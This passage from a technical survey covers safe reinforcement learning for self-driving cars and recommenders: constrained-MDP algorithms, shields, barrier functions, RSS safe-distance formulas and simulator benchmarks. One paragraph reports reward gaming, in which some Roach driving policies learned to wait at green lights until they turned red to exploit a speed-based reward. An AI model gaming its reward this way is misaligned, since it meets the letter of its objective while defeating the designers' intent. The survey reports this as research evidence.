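The algorithm S-OPS, from Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, shows more plainly how a safe policy makes exploration possible. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the safe policy and a more promising one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, write the probability of choosing the safe policy as

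(w − d) / (w − b)

where w is the highest plausible expected cost of the promising policy and b is the cost of the safe one. If w is within the limit, the safe policy is no longer needed.

In the fast-or-slow example, slow driving is safe at a cost of 0, the limit is 0.02, and fast driving has a true cost of 0.1, which the learner does not know. If no drive can cost more than 1, the rule gives:

| Highest plausible cost of fast driving | Slow drives | Fast drives |
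|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |

The last row is the best permitted mix, and the learner approaches it without ever exceeding an expected cost of 0.02.

This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the learner does try the unknown action, but rarely enough that the average stays within the limit even in the worst case. If fast driving caused a crash every time, 2% of the first drives would end in a crash, and this would still count as zero violation in the theory. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless call such limits hard constraints because they apply in every episode.

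If the limit is zero, the formula gives the safe policy a probability of 1, whatever w is. The learner then drives slowly until it can prove that fast driving has zero cost, which it can never learn by driving slowly.

The pace of exploration depends on the safe policy's margin, d − b. If slow driving had a cost of 0.019 instead of 0, the learner in the first row of the table could drive fast only about once in 980 drives. To ease this problem, Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a safer starting policy while staying within the limit. It finds one whose margin is at least half of ρ, the largest margin any policy can achieve.

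For a starting margin m, the regret bound then falls from √K/m to √K/ρ + 1/(mρ), ignoring constants and logarithms. With m = 0.001, ρ = 0.02 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the bound falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve how this bound depends on K and the two margins.

Less pessimism also speeds up learning, as long as the estimated cost never falls below the true one. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) derives a tighter allowance for uncertainty about transitions, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H for episodes of H steps, or tenfold for 100 steps.

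### When nobody can name a safe policy

Liu and colleagues' other algorithm requires only that some strictly safe policy exists and that its cost is known. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and a limit that starts out stricter than the real one and gradually loosens. The total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. But in this total, episodes below the limit can cancel out violations, and the proof depends on the caution built into later episodes to offset earlier violations.

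Müller and colleagues gave the first guarantee for an efficient alternating Lagrangian method that counts every violation, without letting safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. They reward the policy for keeping some randomness and penalise large multipliers, which damps the oscillation. Total violation over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93.

That bound also limits the share of unsafe episodes. If the total excess is at most V, no more than V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. The share of such episodes shrinks at least as fast as K^0.93/(εK), or 1/(εK^0.07). This guarantees that the share tends to zero, which a bound that allows cancellation cannot do, but halving the bound on the share takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. In a simulation with five states, the method stabilized while the standard one kept breaking its limit. The team had to choose the settings by experiment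 because the theorem's settings would have taken too many episodes to show a benefit.

Zuo, Wang and He's algorithm, FlexDOME, adds a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulates. The margin shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, so after an initial period it covers them in every episode. Total violation then grows at most logarithmically. In exchange, the regret bound grows as K^(5/6) over K episodes, so halving the bound on average regret takes 64 times as many episodes. The designer need not supply a safe policy but must specify how far within the limit some policy could stay. In the tests, Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the theoretical safety margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero, but these tests provide little evidence about the margin in the theorem.

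CV-OPS, also from Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, uses a fixed number of episodes to search for a strictly safe policy and then switches to S-OPS. All the violations happen during the search, so their total does not grow with K. The total can still be large, because its bound is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, which is 10,000 when ρ = 0.1.

These methods all assume that some policy keeps costs strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues remove this assumption in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2026). Their algorithm, WC-OPS, requires only that some policy meets the limit exactly.

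| Algorithm | What the designer must know | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a strictly safe policy and its cost | √K | zero |
| MA-OPS | a strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | √K | zero |
| Liu and colleagues' Lagrangian method | the cost of some strictly safe policy | √K | constant, with cancellation |
| CV-OPS | that a strictly safe policy exists | √K | constant, without cancellation |
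| FlexDOME | the margin of some strictly safe policy | K^(5/6) | nearly constant, without cancellation |
| WC-OPS | that some policy meets the limit | √K | √K, without cancellation |

### Limits at every step

Two papers from October 2026 deal with step-wise constraints. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold on the mean cost of each action in each state. An action is safe only if it meets the threshold and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. Reachability methods define their feasible sets similarly.

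Their algorithm starts without a safe policy and treats every action as possibly safe until the data show otherwise, so it breaks the constraint while it learns. The total amount by which it exceeds the safety threshold, summed over all steps, grows as √K, or only as a power of log K if every unsafe action exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) achieves zero violation with several objectives at once, whether the constraint limits the total cost over an episode or the cost of each step. The method needs a strictly safe policy, but it can estimate that policy's cost if the designer does not know it. One version explores safely before anyone decides how to weigh the objectives, then computes a safe policy for any weighting without taking further actions. That would suit a video app whose managers keep changing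 the balance between watch time and likes.

Both papers limit mean costs. If the threshold is 0.1 and a crash costs 1, a manoeuvre that causes a crash one time in twenty has a mean cost of 0.05 and counts as safe.

### Where the assumptions break down

All the algorithms above work with a finite list of states and actions, and their guarantees become useful only after the learner has tried each action in each state many times. Zuo, Wang and He ran their tests on a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. At that size, for a million episodes and 95% confidence, OptPess-LP's allowance for uncertainty exceeds the highest possible cost of a step until the learner has taken the same action in the same situation about 290,000 times. The simulated car described at the start had 120 obstacle readings. Even if each reading could take only two values, there would be more than 10³⁶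 states.

The theorems also assume that the learner observes costs correctly, apart from random noise. A collision sensor nearly meets this assumption, but a recommender can measure only the annoyance that users express. If half of the annoyed users say nothing, a system that appears to be at its limit is causing twice the permitted harm.

Most of the results also require costs and transitions to follow the same probabilities in every episode, but traffic changes with the seasons and users' tastes drift. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that if constraints can change arbitrarily between episodes, no algorithm can guarantee both low regret and low violation. In that setting, WC-OPS guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward available without constraints, where ρ is a worst-case safety margin. If ρ is 0.1, the guarantee is 9% of that reward.

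Starting a new episode also requires that the learner survived the last one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that most algorithms with regret guarantees try every possible behaviour, on the assumption that any loss can be made up later. That assumption fails when a car is destroyed or a user deletes the app.

Finally, the margin ρ has to be large enough for the regret bound to be useful, but with non-negative costs it cannot exceed the limit. If the limit is one crash per 100,000 drives, ρ is at most 0.00001. The term √K/ρ in the bound is then larger than K for any K below ten billion, which is too large to give a useful guarantee about the reward.

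### What would count as safe for a car or a feed?

Li and colleagues suggest that a conservative rule-based controller, which puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits, could serve as a car's safe policy, but they did not test one. Such a controller could be strictly safe under a limit on speeding or leaving the road, since the car controls both. It could not be strictly safe under a limit of zero collisions. Under a small positive limit, someone would first have to measure its crash rate. If the limit were one crash per 100,000 drives, it would take about 600,000 drives without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the controller's rate is at most half the limit.

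A safe starting policy is often easier to find for recommender systems. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues remark that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A notification system can send nothing, which leaves the entire limit as a margin. A feed that must avoid offensive videos could start with videos that moderators have approved. But doing nothing would break a constraint that sets a minimum number of likes or of views for new creators. In that case, the learner could start with the existing system, if it comfortably exceeded the minimum in past logs and users' behaviour has not changed since.

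### Does a simulator escape the argument?

The two-worlds argument does not apply to training in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but it does apply once the policy moves to the road. Suppose two roads are the same in every measurement engineers have taken and differ only in how other drivers respond to an unusually late merge. A simulator built from those measurements fits both roads equally well, so a policy that learned the late merge in simulation may be safe on only one of them.

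According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), if a simulator's predictions are never wrong by more than a known amount, a policy that is safe under every possible error up to that amount is also safe in reality. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, uses such a policy as a fallback while it learns a better one. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, it switches to the fallback.

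SOOPER handles continuous states because its theory assumes that similar states and actions have similar results, with known bounds on how quickly the results can change. Data from safe actions can then rule out some of the dangerous worlds. In practice, the team estimated uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, a method that lacks such bounds.

In five simulated tasks, the team trained the fallback policy under altered physics and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks. The team then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, SOOPER reached roughly twice the reward of the simulator-trained fallback policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

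Tyres do not move, so a slow detour around them is a safe fallback. On a public road, the simulator can also be wrong about how other drivers behave, and engineers can measure that error only in situations their cars have already encountered. Recommender systems have the same problem with simulated users, because logs contain no reactions to videos the old system never showed.

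## Can a separate check stop unsafe actions?

A separate check can stop unsafe actions even when the policy is badly trained, provided that the check's model of the road is right. At each step, the policy proposes an action and the check predicts what could follow. If the prediction is acceptable, the vehicle carries out the action. Otherwise the check substitutes another one, usually braking. The filter at Douyin that blocks a second notification for some minutes after the first is a check of this kind, but it only has to track the time since the first notification, while a check on a car needs a model of how cars move and what other drivers might do.

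### The safe distance in numbers

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules that such a check could apply. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns a driver's duty of care into formulas. Its aim, as Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, puts it, is to make collision avoidance a mathematical theorem for cars that follow the rules. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, which requires a gap of at least

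vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b − v_f²/2b_f

Here v is the rear car's speed and T is its response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a before it responds, then brakes at no less than b. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, T is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
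- It then needs 57.8 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 25 m.
- The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m.

That is slightly more than the 40 m that the two-second rule gives at this speed. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that formally verifies RSS, describes the check, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits while the gap is large enough. Once the gap is too small, the car must begin a fixed evasive response within the response time. In Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, that response is to brake until the car has restored the gap or stopped.

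If the designer assumes the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 23.9 m. But if the road is wet and the rear car manages only 4, it can hit the car in front at about 12 m/s (45 km/h), even if it kept the shorter gap. The theorem still holds, but the car no longer meets its conditions.

### Correcting an action with a learned model

A safety layer learns its model from data. Brahmanage and colleagues describe a version that Dalal and others introduced in 2018. It approximates the next value of a safety measure c, which is positive only in a violation, as a linear function of the action:

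c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)·a

where a is now the action, s′ is the next state and w(s) is a list of weights, one for each part of the action. The method has three steps:

1. Drive with random actions and record c before and after each one.
2. Train a network to output the weights w(s) that best predict the change.
3. In use, replace any action whose predicted c is above zero with the nearest action whose predicted c is zero or less.

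Suppose c is −1, the only action is acceleration, its weight is 0.5 and the policy proposes 3 m/s². The prediction is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 2 m/s², which brings the prediction down to zero.

The layer checks only one step ahead, so its usefulness depends on what c measures. Accelerating at 3 m/s² instead of braking at 5 m/s² changes a car's position by only 4 cm over a tenth of a second. If c measures only the distance to an obstacle, the layer won't correct the action until a crash is unavoidable. If c also includes the stopping distance, the two actions differ by about 3.2 m at 20 m/s, and the layer can intervene in time.

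The correction also interferes with training. In the example, proposals of 3, 4 and 5 m/s² all become 2, so a small change in the proposal doesn't change the action, and the policy receives no gradient to learn from. Brahmanage and colleagues avoid this by replacing the correction with a one-to-one mapping that sends each proposal to a different permitted action. On several benchmarks, their method had less than a tenth as many violations as earlier methods. The learned mapping is not exact, so they still apply the old correction whenever an action falls outside the permitted set.

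### Computing a shield before the drive

A shield uses a finite model of the car and its surroundings to work out the safe actions in advance. The calculation treats driving as a game against an opponent who controls everyone else on the road:

1. Mark every collision state as unsafe.
2. Mark every state from which the opponent can force the car into a marked state, whatever the car does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
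4. For each unmarked state, store the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.
5. On the road, look up the current state and replace any action that is not in its list.

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) tested shields of this type in the driving simulator CARLA. Two cars approached a junction without signals. The model recorded their distances from the junction in steps of 2 m and their speeds in steps of 1 m/s, giving about 1.1 million states. Each car could accelerate, brake or coast. The driver was CARLA's built-in agent, altered to drive recklessly, so the experiment tested the shield and not a learned policy.

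The junction shield received its observations of the other car up to 1.5 seconds late. It allowed for every state that could have arisen since the last observation, and it braked earlier when the delay was longer. It prevented a collision in every scenario, as did a second shield for pedestrians at a crossing. Computing the junction shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with the longest delay.

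A simpler test from the same thesis shows more clearly how this caution reduces performance. In it, a robot collected treasure on a grid while avoiding a child. The shielded robot averaged 42.5 treasures per game with up-to-date observations and 26.8 with observations three steps old.

### A shield that accepts some risk

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of leading to a crash may leave a car with almost no allowed actions. Cano Córdoba therefore used a probabilistic shield for a simulated car park. A learned policy controlled the pedals and steering, and the shield could override only the pedals. In the model, pedestrians moved at random, and children moved more erratically than adults. The shield allowed an action if the best chance of avoiding a crash after taking it was at least a set fraction of the best chance available in that state.

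The comparison was with an automatic emergency brake, over 20 arrangements of pedestrians lasting 20 seconds each.

| Average over the test | Emergency brake | Shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.95 |
| Brake pedal use (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the goal (m) | 13.2 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

The shield braked more gently than the emergency brake at a similar distance from pedestrians, although results varied widely between runs. Using both systems led to the most braking and the least progress. The thesis does not compare collisions, so the experiment is evidence about comfort and not about which system is safer.

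A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of a whole drive. With a threshold of 0.99, a policy may take a 1% risk of crashing at every step, and after 100 such steps the probability that it has crashed is 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) concludes that common shields of this kind guarantee nothing about the overall probability of harm.

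They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policies. Suppose a drive leads to junction 1 or junction 2 with equal probability, each has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. A shield at junction 1 has no information about what the policy would have done at junction 2. Allowing both shortcuts therefore permits the policy that always crashes, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

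Heck and colleagues address this by building a shield gradually from a record of past situations and actions, permitting more actions only while the overall limit still holds. In their experiments, these shields were safe and much less restrictive than the alternatives, but the records may have to be very large.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the policy allocate its risk in advance. The policy starts with a risk budget and, with each action, divides it among the possible next states. The expected budget after the action must not exceed the current one. In the junction example, the policy must assign its risk to one junction or the other beforehand, which gives the shield the information it lacked. They prove that, under the model's worst-case probabilities, their shield allows every safe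 policy and no unsafe one.

### Slowing the approach to danger

Control barrier functions are a way to enforce safety in continuous motion, where a table of states soon becomes too large. Let m(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. Every action must satisfy

m(s′) ≥ (1 − α) m(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and a margin of 10 m, the margin must be at least 9 m after one step and 3.5 m after ten. It can shrink towards zero but never cross it. At each step, a solver finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition. The linear safety layer does nothing until the next step would cross the boundary, whereas a barrier function limits how fast the car approaches it.

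This guarantee requires that every safe state has at least one action that meets the condition. Plain distance to an obstacle doesn't satisfy this requirement, but distance minus stopping distance does, because full braking keeps that margin constant.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) used a related function called a safety index. In its simplest form, the index is the required distance, minus the actual distance, plus a multiple of the closing speed. If the required distance is 10 m, the actual distance is 15 m, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the multiple is 2, the index is 3. Any positive index means danger, so this situation counts as dangerous even though the car is 5 m farther away than required. The team used the index as a cost during training, with a separate multiplier for each state, and did not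 check actions against it on the road. By the end of training, their policy had fewer than half as many failures as plain PPO. They did not prove that the index keeps the car within the safe region.

### Model predictive control beneath a learned decision

Model predictive control plans a short stretch of driving at every step:

1. Measure the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours.
2. Use a model of the car to find the steering and acceleration over the next few seconds that best follow the target speed and lane without a collision.
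3. Carry out only the first command, then start again.

Solving this problem exactly takes too long for a moving car, so Fischer and colleagues' controller uses straight-line approximations around an existing plan, normally the previous one. This works well for refining a plan but can miss a better one, such as passing a slow lorry instead of staying behind it. In their combined method, the learned policy simulates a drive over the next few seconds, and the controller refines that simulated drive.

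They tested each method in 1,000 episodes per traffic level on a simulated three-lane motorway. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Method | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Controller alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Policy and controller | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The combination was the safest in both conditions, but it still failed in at least a fifth of episodes, in a simulator where the other vehicles never changed lanes. The controller's collision constraints are also soft. It is penalized for breaking them but can still do so, which ensures that its search always finds a solution.

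Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, limited the policy to choosing a manoeuvre, such as accelerating or changing lanes, twice a second. A predictive controller works out where the manoeuvre would take the car, and a shield compares this with the predicted positions of nearby vehicles. If the manoeuvre would cause a collision, the car slows down instead. The controller then turns the approved manoeuvre into steering and acceleration.

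In simulation, adding the shield to a Lagrangian method cut the average cost in high-density traffic from 0.23 to 0.02, but it did not reduce collisions. Over 1,200 test drives at three traffic densities, there were about five collisions without the shield and eight with it, too few to rule out chance. The shielded policy also had about five when it used a better method of estimating future reward and cost. The cost counts failed and difficult merges as well as collisions, so the shield may have reduced those merges without making a crash less likely. Li and colleagues' proof that the shield improves safety assumes that each replacement action is safer than the original.

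### Wrong models

Li and colleagues' vehicle model leaves out friction and inertia, which matter most in an emergency at high speed. Cano Córdoba describes a similar weakness. If the real world reaches a state that is impossible in the model, the shield's behaviour is undefined. A more cautious model helps, but the shield then intervenes more often.

Another approach is to account for the model's uncertainty. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate a range for each transition probability, then plan for the worst value in that range. Suppose the risk budget is 1% and the policy reserves all of it for a busy crossing that the car may or may not reach. If the samples show only that the car reaches the crossing in 8% to 15% of cases, the policy can take a risk of at most 6.7% there. If more data narrows the range to 9% to 11%, it can take a risk of up to 9.1%. The guarantee holds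 at a confidence level that the designer chooses. In their experiments, shields that used single best estimates instead of ranges could exceed the risk limit.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a rule once for every possible value of an unknown quantity, then tighten its bounds as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. It may accelerate only if the distance left is at least

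vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2B

where T is the time until the next decision, A is the acceleration and B is the braking rate. This is the RSS formula for an obstacle that does not move.

Suppose the driver commands braking of 5 m/s², but the train may deliver as little as 60% of that, and a slope may take away another 0.5 m/s². The worst-case braking is then 2.5 m/s², so the shield must allow 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements show that the train delivers at least 90% and loses at most 0.1 m/s², the worst case improves to 4.4 m/s², and the distance falls to 45 m. New knowledge can only make the shield less restrictive, so it never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the method in four case studies. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee again holds only with high probability, and only if the unknown quantity behaves as the designer assumed,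 which may not be the case if braking was measured on dry track and the track is now icy.

### No safe action left

In CARLA, rounding positions and speeds to the nearest value in the model occasionally put the car in a state for which the shield had no safe action. No collision followed, and a finer grid would make such cases rarer. The car park system used a separate shield for each pedestrian, so in principle one could require braking while another required acceleration. This never happened in the tests, since hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speed, but on a motorway a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

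A safe fallback, which learning without violations also needs, prevents this problem only while the assumptions behind it hold. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what to do once they fail. Their main example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The original shield assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a rule. Their system then repairs the shield:

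1. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the policy.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
3. A second program tests whether the shield can still meet all its requirements.
4. If not, the first program weakens a requirement. In this case, the pump must run at high water only if there is no methane.
5. The system computes a new shield and resumes.

The team trained policies while the assumption held and tested them after it failed. Success means meeting the repaired requirements.

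| Method | Success in training | Success after the change | Actions overridden after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Repaired shield | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | none |

In a second test, in the video game Seaquest, a submarine began to use oxygen at twice the rate assumed in the shield's rules. The unchanged shield failed, while the repaired one kept the submarine from running out of oxygen every time. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also never ran out, but they scored 20 and 22 points, compared with 59 for the repaired shield. Neither test involved driving. A car at 20 m/s can't pause while a program rewrites its rules, as a pump controller can, so it would need another safe action in the meantime.

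### Caution that prevents progress

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Their own rule carries some of that risk. If another car moves into the middle of a 43 m gap, the gap shrinks to about 20 m and the car behind has to brake. In heavy traffic this could happen repeatedly. Narrower bounds on braking, as in Feng and colleagues' method, shorten the gap while keeping the proof.

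Georgescu and colleagues include progress in the specification. Even after repairs, their shield must leave a way to clear the high water eventually. This requirement revealed a hidden assumption in the original rules. The pump can't run while methane is present, so the team had to assume that methane would sometimes be absent for two steps in a row. Similarly, a shield for a car waiting to merge would have to assume that a usable gap will eventually appear. The shield only keeps progress possible, and the policy still has to select the actions that achieve it.

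### Other people's mistakes

In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them steers into it. RSS therefore cannot guarantee zero collisions. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the goal is for the car never to cause an accident. After a crash, a court or an insurer can use the rules to assign responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, though this is less useful to passengers.

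The assumptions about other people don't cover every case either. If the front car in the earlier example hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 68 m instead of 43 m. It would still stop in time if it could brake at 8 m/s², because the formula assumes only 4 m/s². The CARLA shield guards against anything a pedestrian might do at up to 2 m/s, but a running child is faster. Raising these assumed values makes the check safer but the car slower. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the most extreme values make driving impossible.

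### A policy that relies on the check

A policy trained behind a check may never learn to be safe by itself. If a shield turns every dangerous attempt to overtake into waiting, proposing to overtake earns the same reward as proposing to wait, so training doesn't favor either. Li and colleagues' method stores the replacement action in its training data instead of the original, so the critic learns the value of the safe action but gets no example of what the dangerous one would have led to. The mine pump's repaired shield still overrode 19% of actions after training.

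This does no harm while the check works, but it leaves the car with little protection if a sensor fails or the model is wrong. The simplest remedy is to count every override as a cost. The designer can then limit overrides like any other cost, and the policy learns to stop proposing dangerous actions without having to carry any out. Testing the policy in a simulator with the check switched off shows how many crashes the check has been preventing.

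## How well do constrained policies drive?

Without a separate check to correct their actions, constrained policies reach the destination in most simulated drives, but they crash or leave the road far more often than human drivers do. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, and the results can change sharply with the surrounding traffic, the test scenes and the training run.

### Five algorithms on recorded roads

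Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five constrained algorithms (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO, P3O, and TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier) on the replayed Waymo and nuPlan scenes described at the start. For each dataset, they used 5,000 scenes for training and another 1,000 for testing. Every algorithm trained for 3.84 million steps with each of four random seeds.

They also trained a second version of each algorithm, with a predictor of approaching danger:

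1. After each simulated drive, label every step with the number of steps left before the next crash or departure from the road, up to a maximum of 60.
2. Sort the labels into 30 bins of two steps each. The last bin also holds the steps with no violation ahead.
3. Train a network to estimate the probability of each bin from what the car currently observes.
4. Add those probabilities to the policy's input.

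A cost critic also estimates future cost, but it is used only during training, whereas the policy keeps using the predictor while it drives. Each prediction takes 52 milliseconds, about half the time available to a car that chooses ten actions a second.

Each cell in the table gives the result for the algorithm alone, then the result with the predictor. Cost is the average per scene, and success is the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination.

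| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 / 1.52 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 3.26 / 1.33 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 / 1.54 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 1.57 / 1.15 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| TRPO with PID | 1.15 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.92 | 2.49 / 5.17 | 0.52 / 0.71 |
| CRPO | 2.61 / 1.60 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 1.56 / 3.52 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| P3O | 1.96 / 1.25 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 3.24 / 2.75 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
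| Replayed human driving | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 2.03, and each crash or departure from the road adds 2 to the cost. The standard deviation was 8, so a minority of bad scenes must account for most of the average, rather than one such event in every scene.

On the Waymo scenes, the predictor cut PPO-Lagrangian's cost by about a quarter and raised its success rate from 81% to 90%, but its cost was still almost ten times that of replayed human driving. On nuPlan, CRPO without the predictor had the highest success rate of any learned policy, and adding the predictor more than doubled its cost. TRPO with PID reached more destinations when the predictor was added, but its cost doubled. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets.

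The paper defines a limit on expected cost but never gives its value, so these results don't show whether the policies kept to it. If the limit was 25, which other researchers use with the same software library, every average in the table is far below it, and the constraint may have had no effect by the end of training. If it was 0.1, every learned policy exceeded it by a factor of at least 11. Keswani and Bhattacharyya also did not train an unconstrained policy on these scenes, so the results can't show how much the constraint contributed.

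The paper's statistical tests compare two policies scene by scene, so a significant result shows that those two policies differ, but not that retrained policies would differ in the same way. The paper calls the effects large and reports an effect size of 0.85 for PPO-Lagrangian's gain in success on the Waymo scenes. But under the paper's own formula, the effect size can be at most 0.30 when a yes-or-no outcome improves in a net 90 of 1,000 scenes. A value of 0.85 would fit a calculation that left out every scene in which both policies had the same outcome.

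The test also covers little driving. The Waymo scenes average about 130 metres, so 1,000 of them total roughly 130 km. A policy that never crashed over that distance could still crash once every 100 km on average.

### Unfamiliar roads and noisy sensors

A policy that stays within its limit in the traffic it trained on may exceed it on other roads. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested this by moving policies between the two datasets without further training. TRPO with PID had a cost of 9.70 on nuPlan after training on Waymo scenes, compared with 2.49 after training on nuPlan. CRPO, trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo, reached its destination in 90% of scenes but had a cost of 7.61.

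Some policies did better on a new dataset than policies trained on it. CPO trained on Waymo scenes had a lower cost on nuPlan than CPO trained there, 2.13 against 3.26, with the same success rate. Keswani and Bhattacharyya think more varied training data helps, since the Waymo scenes average 85 vehicles and the nuPlan scenes 52. They also conclude that the predictor improves performance on unfamiliar roads, but the evidence is weak. The predictor lowered cost in six of the ten combinations of algorithm and transfer direction, and raised success in five.

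Sensor errors caused a larger change. The researchers added random Gaussian noise to the car's distance readings and tested the policies on 500 Waymo scenes at each noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise, but with the predictor it stayed below 3 at every level. The predictor receives the same noisy readings, so it adds no information about the road, but with it the policy's steering and acceleration changed less under noise. The experiment tested only Gaussian noise, whereas fog or a dirty sensor might hide an obstacle completely.

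### Ending the drive at the first crash

Many researchers train driving policies without any cost limit. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used ordinary PPO with a simple reward at each step:

r = (progress along the route) × (product of soft penalties) − T

Progress is the percentage of the route covered during that step, so a complete route is worth 100. Each soft penalty is a factor that equals 1 unless the car is breaking a lesser rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it is smaller. A collision ends the episode. T is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and is otherwise 0.

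The main loss from a crash is therefore the reward the car could have earned on the rest of the route, and this loss shrinks as the car nears the end. Suppose a car has covered 90% of its route and can finish only by driving into a gap with a 50% risk of collision. Ignoring the discount, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, while waiting forever earns nothing, so the reward favours the attempt. A 1% limit on the chance of a collision would rule it out in almost every drive.

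Jaeger and colleagues chose this reward partly because more elaborate ones contain loopholes. An earlier planner, Roach, earned reward for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some of its policies learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. Roach's reward also worked badly with large batches of experience, which researchers need in order to train on many simulators at once. When the batch grew from 256 to 1,024 samples, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 under Roach's reward and rose from 21 to 38 under the simple one.

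The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions, with a maximum of 100. After training on 300 million samples, CaRL scored 64 on a benchmark of 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, each with 5 to 21 staged situations that could lead to a crash. Roach scored 22 and another reinforcement learning planner, Think2Drive, scored 7. A rule-based planner scored 73, although it received details of the staged situations that no real perception system could provide. All the planners also received the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors did not affect the scores.

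### Learning from copies of itself

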